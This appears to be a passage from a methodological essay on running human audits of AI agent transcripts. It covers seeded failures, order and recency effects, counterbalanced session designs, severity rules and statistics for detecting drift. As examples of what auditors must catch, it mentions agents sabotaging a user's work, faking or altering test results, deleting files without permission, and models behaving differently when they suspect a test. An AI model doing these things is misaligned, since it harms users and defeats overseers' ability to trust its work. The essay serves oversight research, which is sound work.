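where *r* is the old reliability and *k* is the new length divided by the old. For 20 seeds instead of 100, *k* is 0.2 and reliability drops to about 0.32. If auditors differ as much as screeners do, then less than a third of the variation in their scores would be real. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, a reviewer who read 50 transcripts a week would need more than a year to see 100 seeds.

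### How order breaks the estimate

A single detection rate for a whole session can hide a fall in attention. A study cited in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a security research centre, used seeded images to follow airport screeners over time and found that their performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Auditors read at a different pace, so the ten-minute figure may not apply to them, but a team can use the same method to calculate separate detection rates for early and late transcripts.

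Take the same session, with ten seeds in each half.

| Part of the session | Seeds found | Real failures found | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 9 of 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Second half | 6 of 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Both halves, estimated separately and added | 15 of 20 | 12 | 18.3 |
| Whole session, estimated at once | 15 of 20 | 12 | 16 |

Estimating each half separately gives about 18 real failures, so the auditors missed about 6 instead of 4. The single estimate is too low because it uses a detection rate of 75% for every failure, while most of the failures came in the half where the auditors caught only 60% of the seeds. If the auditors had instead found nine real failures in the first half and three in the second, the separate estimates would add up to 15, and the single estimate of 16 would be too high.

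This error appears only when attention changes during the session and real failures are also more common in one part of it. If each half contained nine real failures, auditors with the same detection rates would find about 13.5 of the 18, and the single estimate would be correct, at 13.5 × 20/15 = 18. Putting the transcripts in random order prevents the error on average, because real failures are then equally likely to fall anywhere in the session.

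The seeds also need to be spread out. If the team had put all 20 in the first half, the auditors would have found about 18 of them, and the formula would have given 12 × 20/18, or about 13 real failures, so the auditors would have seemed to miss only one. The seeded failures also need to occur at different points within the transcripts. If every seed went wrong in its first few turns, the team could not tell from the seeds whether auditors read to the end.

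Dividing a session leaves fewer seeds in each part, so the result for each part is less certain. The auditors in the example missed one seed in the first half and four in the second. If their attention had stayed the same, five misses would still have split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. The fall from 90% to 60% is therefore weak evidence that these auditors got worse. A team could combine the results of many similar sessions before deciding how much attention falls.

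Easy seeds can also hide a decline. A tired auditor might still notice an agent that announces it is deleting the test results, but miss one that quietly changes a single number. If all the seeds are as obvious as the deletion, the detection rate could stay at 100% while the auditor misses more and more subtle failures.

### How seeds affect the verdict

Seeding makes failures more common. If a model fails in 0.8% of runs, 250 transcripts contain two failures on average. Adding 20 seeded failures raises the share to about 8%. That should help auditors stay alert, but the measured detection rate then applies only to sessions with seeds. A team that seeds one session in ten and assumes the same detection rate for the other nine will probably underestimate what its auditors miss.

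The planted failures may also change what auditors think of the model. Someone who has just read 20 severe failures may think worse of it. But auditors who see many blatant failures could start to excuse borderline ones, through the shift in standards that Levari and colleagues found. Seeding might then help auditors detect clear failures and still make their verdict too lenient.

The seeds are easy to remove from the count. In the example, the auditors flagged 27 of 220 transcripts (12%) with the seeds included, and 12 of the model's own 200 transcripts (6%) without them. Adjusting for missed failures raises the estimated failure rate to 8%, or 9% if the team estimates each half separately.

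It is much harder to remove the seeds from an auditor's memory. An auditor who learns at the end that 15 of the 27 failures were planted has to guess what impression the other 12 would have left on their own. Seeds in the last few transcripts are a particular worry, because they might hurt the model's verdict in the same way that late failures lowered the robot arm's overall rating. It is safer to calculate the verdict from the item scores for the model's own transcripts, or to have someone who never saw the seeds decide it.

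Airports avoid part of this problem by telling screeners about each detected fake immediately, which leaves them little time to form a false belief about the passenger. Auditors who received the same feedback would know immediately that the failure was not the model's own. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as fakes may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake. An auditor who flags real sabotage and reads "not a seed" might likewise conclude that the flag was a false alarm. Any flag that does not match a seed therefore needs a second look, just as airport staff search a bag when the system reports no fake.

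### Whether to tell auditors about the seeds

Cameron describes planting faults without telling the testers, who may work differently if they know somebody is checking. Pistillo and colleagues note that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because both human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. An auditor who believes that a planted transcript is real might report a serious incident or ask a company to shut down a working system. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since auditors who discover one fake will suspect others. Finally, knowing that there is something to find may keep auditors motivated through a long run of good outputs, and secrecy gives up that benefit.

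The airport screeners knew about the seeding, and their scores still predicted how well they did on covert tests. That supports telling auditors that some transcripts are seeds while hiding how many there are, where they appear and what kinds of failure they contain. If every session has seeds, the extra alertness is part of auditors' normal work and no longer makes the test unrepresentative. A team could still run an occasional unannounced test, with someone ready to step in before anyone acts on a false report.

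An auditor who knows about the seeds may ignore a shocking transcript because it seems too bad to be real, a risk that secrecy avoids. Auditors should be instructed to flag every failure, including those they think are planted, so that the person who holds the list of seeds can separate the planted failures from the real ones.

### What a spot-check can miss

Seeds measure how well auditors read the transcripts in front of them. A spot-check, in which auditors closely examine only a sample, can also fail because the sample contains no failures. If 2% of a model's transcripts contain a failure and an auditor reads 50 at random, the chance of including at least one failure is

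1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%.

Overlooked failures lower the chance further, as with the rare cheating described earlier. If the auditor notices 75% of the failures they read, the chance of catching at least one falls to 53%, and they would need to read 199 transcripts instead of 149 to raise it to 95%.

A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. If an auditor who misses nothing finds no failures in 50 transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 5.8%. If the auditor catches only 75% of failures, the limit rises to about 7.8%. A team that reports a clean spot-check should also report this upper limit.

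These figures apply only to random samples. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 of 180 agent transcripts to check automatic labels. The reviewer chose the transcripts, guided partly by the automatic flags, and could see the labels during the review. For 67 of the 90, the reviewer confirmed every label in a single step. The reported 100% agreement on whether answers were correct (95% interval 94.6% to 100%) comes entirely from those 67. The interval accounts for chance, but not for how the reviewer chose the transcripts or for the influence of the visible labels. The paper acknowledges both problems.

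The same review shows why simple agreement is a poor measure when something is rare. The reviewer found that the agent had genuinely verified its work in only 6 of 81 transcripts. A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. The paper therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

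*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a better method, stratified random sampling. The researchers divided the transcripts into groups, had human graders check a random sample from each, and reweighted the results so that heavily sampled groups did not count for more than their share. An audit team could group transcripts by date or by position in the log, which would guarantee that the sample included late ones.

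An auditor who reads only the start of a log can miss failures that arise later. Someone who read only the opening turns of Mythos 5's simulated attack, for example, would have missed the rise in its invalid justifications. Suppose each transcript has 50 turns, 2% of transcripts contain one bad turn, and the auditor has time to read 500 turns. The table shows the chance that the auditor reads at least one bad turn.

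| What the auditor reads | Bad turns equally likely anywhere | Bad turns only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| The first 10 turns of 50 transcripts | 18% | 0% |
| One of the five 10-turn blocks, picked at random, from each of 50 transcripts | 18% | 18% |
| All of 10 transcripts | 18% | 18% |

If failures are equally likely at every turn, reading only the openings of transcripts misses no more of them than reading the same number of turns elsewhere. If the failures all come late, it finds none, however many transcripts the auditor opens. Reading random blocks of turns avoids this problem and covers more transcripts than reading a few in full. It works less well when a failure is recognizable only in context. For example, an agent might promise in turn 3 not to touch a file and then delete it in turn 45. An auditor who reads only the block containing turn 45 may see nothing wrong with the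 deletion.

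## How to order, score and analyse an audit session

An audit team can balance out much of the effect of order on item scores by showing the items to different auditors in different orders. It can also stop order from changing how much each item counts by calculating the verdict from those scores.

### A session with 8 auditors and 40 items

Suppose a team wants eight auditors to judge one model. It draws 32 of the model's transcripts at random and adds 8 seeded failures, making 40 items. An organiser who will not score anything picks out the eight real transcripts that look most likely to contain a severe failure, perhaps with an AI grader's help. The organiser then divides the 40 items into four blocks of ten, labelled A to D, each containing two seeded failures, two of the eight selected transcripts and six of the remaining real ones.

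The team then counterbalances the orders, giving different auditors different ones so that each item appears equally often early and late. Four orders are enough if they form a Latin square, a grid in which each letter appears once in every row and once in every column. The team randomly assigns two auditors to each row.

| Auditors | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
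|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 and 6 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 and 7 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 and 8 | D | A | C | B |

Every item now falls in each quarter of the session for exactly two auditors. In this square, each block also comes straight after each of the others once. If block A makes auditors harsher on whatever they read next, that effect falls equally on the other three blocks. A simpler square that moves ABCD along one place per row would not spread the effect evenly, because B would follow A in three of the four rows.

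Shuffling all 40 items separately for each auditor would balance their positions on average but leave them uneven in any one session. The chance that none of the eight auditors sees a given item in their first ten is 0.75⁸, or 10%, so about four of the 40 items would not appear in any auditor's first ten.

Within each block, the organiser shuffles the ten items separately for each auditor. Otherwise, the two auditors on the same row would read each transcript immediately after the same one, as all the raters of a set did in the machine-translation study. Shuffling also makes it harder to guess where the seeds are.

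At ten minutes per item, the session takes each auditor 6 hours and 40 minutes. The software should require a score for each item before it shows the next one. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) cites a study in which financial auditors under time pressure seemed to skip some items in a sample when the risk was low.

This design is inefficient for finding rare failures, because all eight auditors read the same 32 transcripts. If 0.8% of a model's runs contain cheating, there is only a 23% chance that any of those 32 does. If each auditor reads 32 different transcripts, the chance rises to 87%. A team searching for rare failures should divide most of the transcripts among the auditors at random and have everyone read only a small shared set. The full design is better for borderline behaviour, where the transcripts are hard to judge.

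Two auditors can still balance the order by reading the transcripts in opposite directions. If one reads a transcript third, the other reads it thirty-eighth, so every transcript has the same average position. This cancels a steady drift in their standards, but not a lapse that affects only the middle of the session. An auditor working alone can only randomise the order.

### What counterbalancing cancels

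Suppose a session is divided into four equal blocks, and auditors catch 90% of the failures in the first, 85% in the second, 75% in the third and 70% in the last. If everyone read the blocks in the same order, each auditor would have a 90% chance of catching a failure in the first block but only a 70% chance of catching an equally obvious one in the last. A type of failure that came late would therefore look rarer than it was. With the Latin square, every item has the same average chance of detection, 80%, so comparisons between items are fair. Auditors would still miss a fifth of the failures, and reordering the items cannot recover them.

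Counterbalancing also leaves each auditor's impression as biased as before. Suppose auditors fail the model only if its one severe failure comes in the last quarter of their session. With the Latin square, two of the eight would fail it and six would pass it. The team might conclude that two of its auditors were unusually strict, when they had only read the transcripts in a different order.

Averaging impressions across orders removes the bias only if the upward and downward biases are equal. In the robot-arm experiment, counterbalancing would not have made the overall ratings match the item scores, because the overall ratings averaged 3.06 out of 7 across the three orders and the item scores averaged 3.60.

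### Calculating the verdict from item scores

It is safer to have auditors score each item against written criteria than to ask them for an overall impression. The team then combines the scores using a rule it chose before the session. A total, average or maximum does not depend on the order of the scores, so order can affect the verdict only by changing the scores of individual items.

The criteria should describe things an auditor can point to in a transcript. "The agent deleted a file outside its task without permission" is easier to apply consistently than "the agent behaved recklessly". A simple scale might be 0 for no failure, 1 for minor, 2 for serious and 3 for severe, with an example of each. Auditors could reread the examples before every block. That may help keep their standards steady, but nobody seems to have tested it, and asking people to be consistent did not stop the shift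 in the experiment with coloured dots.

Some evidence suggests that rules help people score more accurately. In *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, a rule-based method brought analysts' threat scores closer to reference levels that the researchers had set with a senior expert's help. Feedback from a group brought the scores closer still.

The team also has to decide what to do when auditors disagree about an item. A majority vote works badly for failures that are hard to see. If each of the eight auditors independently has a 25% chance of noticing a particular failure, there is a 90% chance that at least one flags it, but only about a 3% chance that at least five do.

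One flag should therefore be enough to trigger a review. The auditor quotes the part of the transcript that shows the failure, and two reviewers from outside the session each score that transcript against the criteria. The organiser should mix in some unflagged transcripts, because reviewers who see mostly failures might excuse borderline cases.

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony recommend a similar method for executives. In their Mediating Assessments Protocol, a company decides in advance which aspects of a choice to assess, assesses each one independently, and makes the final evaluation only after completing them all. Kahneman said in an interview published by the NZ Herald that an essential purpose was to "delay intuition". The method draws on research into hiring, where interviewers also tend to judge too soon.

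Their protocol still ends in a human judgement, which could give too much weight to whichever assessment came last. Calculating the verdict from the scores removes that risk but makes the verdict depend entirely on the criteria. A useful compromise is to ask auditors for their impressions after they submit all their scores, without counting those impressions in the verdict. If most of them think the model is worse than its scores suggest, the team can look for a kind of failure missing from the criteria, add it, and have the auditors check all 40 items for it.

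### When one failure should decide the verdict

An average can give a severe failure too little weight. If an agent sabotages its user's work once, 31 harmless transcripts shouldn't make up for it. The team can address this by setting a severity rule in advance, for example that the model fails if its average score is above 0.25 or if the reviewers confirm even one severe failure.

| Confirmed failures in 32 transcripts | Average score | Verdict |
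|---|---|---|
| Four minor | 0.13 | Pass |
| Five serious | 0.31 | Fail, because of the average |
| One severe | 0.09 | Fail, because of the severity rule |

The model with the severe failure has the lowest average of the three, so ranking by average alone would have placed it as the safest. The limit of 0.25 is an example, and a real team would base its own limit on how the developer plans to use the model.

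Under this rule, one mistaken score can fail a good model. If scoring wrongly rated 1% of harmless transcripts "severe", a harmless model would fail 28% of 32-transcript sessions (1 − 0.99³²). The rule should therefore require both reviewers to give a score of 3 independently. They may still make the same mistake, especially if the criteria are vague, so the team should publish the transcript or describe it in enough detail for others to judge.

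No list of severe failures will be complete, because models do things that nobody expected. When auditors find a failure that isn't on the list, reviewers can decide how severe it is from a description of that behaviour alone, before they learn how the model did on everything else. If they decide afterwards, their impression of the rest of the session may influence their judgement.

Some teams may prefer weights to a strict rule, perhaps counting one severe failure as ten minor ones. Weighting also works in any order, provided the team chooses the weights before it sees the results.

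### Probing first and scoring later

A Latin square fixes the order of probes in advance, so an auditor who chooses each probe based on the last cannot use one. The sensible solution is for some people to explore first and others to measure afterwards.

In the first phase, auditors probe the model in whatever order they like and write down each weakness they find. The team then writes new test cases, perhaps 20 that target one weakness and 20 that represent ordinary use, and fixes the number before running them. Scorers who took no part in the probing receive all 40 transcripts in a counterbalanced order. The team reports the two results separately, for example as 11 failures in the 20 targeted cases and none in the 20 ordinary ones. No failures in only 20 ordinary cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

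Probers make poor scorers partly because of what they know. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, Kennedy studied the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what you know when judging how things would look without it. Telling people that they would have to justify their judgements did not reduce this bias in either business students or professional auditors. Someone who has spent a day uncovering a model's habit of faking test results may see faking in an ambiguous transcript that a newcomer would pass. The prober could be right, but a scorer should be able to reach the same conclusion from the transcript and the written criteria, which probers can still help to write.

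Medical researchers have long separated treatment from scoring in this way. *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* describes a trial in which assessors did not know which treatment each participant had received. The researchers withheld clinical records from the assessors and reminded participants not to reveal their treatment. Assessors still found out in 29 assessments (8.4%) at 16 weeks, and the researchers gave those cases to other raters. An audit team should expect leaks, record them, and have a spare scorer ready.

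### When auditors should see background information

Order also matters when scoring a single item, because an auditor may read the transcript before or after learning what other people think of it. Forensic scientists control this with a method called linear sequential unmasking, in which they analyse the evidence from a crime scene and record a conclusion before they see any material about a suspect. *Biased and Biasing* adds that they should begin with the information that is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. For example, a detective would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

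An auditor could similarly score an agent's actions before reading the agent's closing summary, the AI grader's label or a colleague's opinion. The auditor would still need any facts the criteria depend on, such as whether the agent had permission to delete files.

An audit team should choose one sequence for all its auditors, because it isn't always clear which information is the most objective. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a file about alleged child abuse. About 37% would read the transcript of the child's interview first, then watch the recording, and read the suspect's statement last. Another 31% would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Supporters of the recording called it the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway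 them.

Information revealed late still affects the final judgement. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, gave 252 people who worked in death investigation four cases, each involving a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. The background story and scene photographs suggested suicide for some participants and homicide for others, and came either before or after the autopsy photographs. Participants gave an opinion after each stage. Adding up the published counts for the four cases gives these final decisions.

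| What the background suggested | Decisions that matched it when it came first | Decisions that matched it when it came last |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 59 of 132 (45%) | 94 of 138 (68%) |
| Homicide | 82 of 140 (59%) | 99 of 124 (80%) |

Dror and colleagues' counts point to a sizeable recency effect, although nearly half of the possible final answers were missing. The researchers suggest instead that the order had little or no influence in these cases because the background was so powerful. A conclusion that matches the background isn't necessarily a mistake, since investigators often need the background to tell suicide from homicide. But people who saw the same material should not have reached such different conclusions.

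Late release therefore helps mainly because it leaves a record of what the auditor thought before it. The audit team should keep that first score and let the auditor change it only for a stated reason, such as a newly revealed permission that makes a deletion acceptable. The team should not count a change that follows the grader's label if the auditor cites nothing in the transcript to support it.

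The method has had little testing in everyday work. When CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, described a worksheet for applying it, the developers were still looking for laboratories to try it. Examiners may also resist the method. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of more than 400 forensic scientists in 21 countries, few of whom believed bias affected them personally. Many thought willpower alone could prevent it. Auditors who think the same way are unlikely to hide the grader's labels from themselves, so the software should do it.

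### Remedies for judgements that no rule covers

Some audit questions, such as whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, don't fit a formula, and somebody has to weigh the evidence as a whole. Researchers have tested several ways of reducing order effects in such judgements, mostly with financial auditors deciding whether a struggling company could stay in business. They were usually trying to remove recency bias.

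In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, participants received training to help them understand the task and assess the evidence, but recency remained significant. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that experience reduced recency, but *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* found recency in 57 auditors and no such benefit from experience. Pietsch and Messier also describe a market experiment in which recency persisted even though participants earned more for performing well, but the experiment had no unpaid group for comparison.

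Remedies that make people think harder have worked better. Kennedy argued that people show recency because it saves effort, so requiring them to justify their judgements should reduce it. This requirement eliminated recency among business students. The professional auditors showed no recency even without the requirement, and Kennedy suspected that they were already used to defending their work.

That explanation looks less convincing after a larger study. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, tested 253 experienced auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. They found recency both when auditors updated a running verdict and when they gave one judgement at the end. The length of the evidence may explain the difference. Kennedy's eight pieces averaged 13 words each, while the eight that Koch and colleagues used for the end-of-session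 judgement averaged 73. Agent transcripts are far longer, so an AI lab shouldn't rely on its auditors' professional habits to protect them from recency.

Koch and colleagues also tested whether sceptical auditors were less biased. In the running-verdict experiment, overall scepticism made no significant difference. Auditors who scored higher on the traits most relevant to examining evidence, such as suspending judgement, showed somewhat less recency, but that result was only marginally significant.

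Written explanations take little effort and have better support as a remedy. In *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment* (Cushing and Ahlawat, 1996), auditors who updated their judgement step by step showed recency only if they did not have to document their work. *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) reports that a simple self-review also eliminated recency among junior auditors. Before giving an opinion, an auditor of an AI model could list the main evidence for and against the developer's argument, including some from early and late in the session.

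The evidence for group review is more mixed. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (Ahlawat and Fogarty, 2003) found recency in individual auditors but not in groups. Reekers and colleagues studied 99 audit seniors and found that order effects persisted despite group help when the level of fraud was low, but not when it was high. *Analyzing the recency effects on long series audit information* (Rambing, Utami and Kristianti, 2019) found that discussion reduced recency when accounting students received information piece by piece, but not when they received it all at once.

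Groups in Ahlawat and Fogarty's experiment were also more confident than individuals, which could make a biased verdict harder to challenge. If a team does hold a discussion, each auditor should write down an opinion first. Otherwise the first person to speak could influence the others, creating another order effect.

These remedies may not work against primacy. Accountability did not remove it among the frisbee players who rated clips, and people who explain away late evidence may already be thinking hard. Some audit judgements may not need a remedy. Monroe and Ng's *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments* found that order did not influence 70 auditors' assessments of how prone a company's accounts were to error.

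### Testing the item scores for order effects

After the session, the team can check whether order affected the scores. The 40 items and 8 auditors produce 320 scores, and a regression can separate the possible influences on them:

Yᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + cPᵢⱼ + dLᵢⱼ + error

where

- Yᵢⱼ is the score that auditor i gave item j.
- m is a constant.
- aᵢ is how harsh auditor i is compared with the others.
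- bⱼ is how bad item j is, judging by everyone's scores.
- Pᵢⱼ is the item's position in that auditor's session, from 0 for the first item to 1 for the last.
- Lᵢⱼ is the score that the auditor gave the previous item.

If order had no effect, c and d would both be zero. If c were −0.3, auditors would score the same transcript 0.3 points more leniently at the end of the session than at the start. As in the equation for the machine-translation ratings, d is positive if each score shifts towards the previous one and negative if it shifts away from it. Here bⱼ can replace the expert reference scores because all eight auditors rate every item.

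Counterbalancing allows the regression to separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its quality. If every auditor had read the items in the same order, the last ten might also have been the worst, and the regression could not have separated the two effects. If one auditor leaves after two blocks, the session is no longer balanced, but the regression can partly correct for the missing scores.

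The regression works out each auditor's harshness from the same 40 scores it uses to estimate d, so one high score makes that auditor's other scores look slightly low. This pushes d down by roughly 1/39, or 0.026, even when the previous item has no influence. The effect on translation ratings was about the same size, so this error could hide a similar effect. The team can avoid most of the problem by replacing the auditor's own previous score with the average score the other seven auditors gave that item.

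A team can detect only a fairly large drift from one session. If all 320 scores are informative and the auditors drift in the same way, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a change of a little over half a standard deviation between the first item and the last. Auditors may also drift in opposite directions, so that their changes cancel out, and the team should therefore plot each person's scores by position as well.

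Rare failures weaken the test further. If all eight auditors give 30 of the model's 32 transcripts a zero, those transcripts provide very little information about drift in either direction. Nearly all the information comes from the other two transcripts and the eight seeds, which account for 80 of the 320 scores. The seeds are especially useful because the same eight appear in every quarter of the session, giving auditors 16 chances per quarter to catch one. A fall in detection from one quarter to the next therefore can't be caused by harder seeds.

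For pass-or-fail scores, the team should use a logistic version of the equation, which models the odds of a fail. Niu, Bradley and colleagues discuss many-facet Rasch modelling as an alternative to the usual statistics on agreement between raters. It places rater harshness and item difficulty on a common scale, and a team could add position as a further factor.

### Why comparing verdicts needs so many auditors

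Testing whether order changed an overall verdict is much harder, because each auditor gives only one and the team has to compare groups. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²,

where *d* is now the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a difference of half a standard deviation,

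n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.25 = 62.7,

so each group needs 63 auditors, or 126 in all.

Larger effects can be detected with fewer auditors, but still more than most audits have. In the running-verdict experiment by Koch and colleagues, auditors put the company's chance of survival at 63.4% on average when the good news came last and 48.7% when the bad news did. The standard deviation within each group was about 20 points, so the gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, although the groups already differed slightly at the start. Detecting an effect that large takes about 29 auditors per group.

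With four people in each group, a team of eight would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation effect, so finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence about whether order had mattered. Most audits cannot realistically detect order effects in the verdicts, so they have to be designed to prevent them.

An organisation that runs many audits could learn more by pooling them. If it randomly assigned half of each eight-person team to see the failures early and the other half to see them late, it would reach 63 auditors per group after 16 sessions, provided that each session used different auditors. It could use old transcripts with known failures, so that no current model's verdict depended on the experiment.
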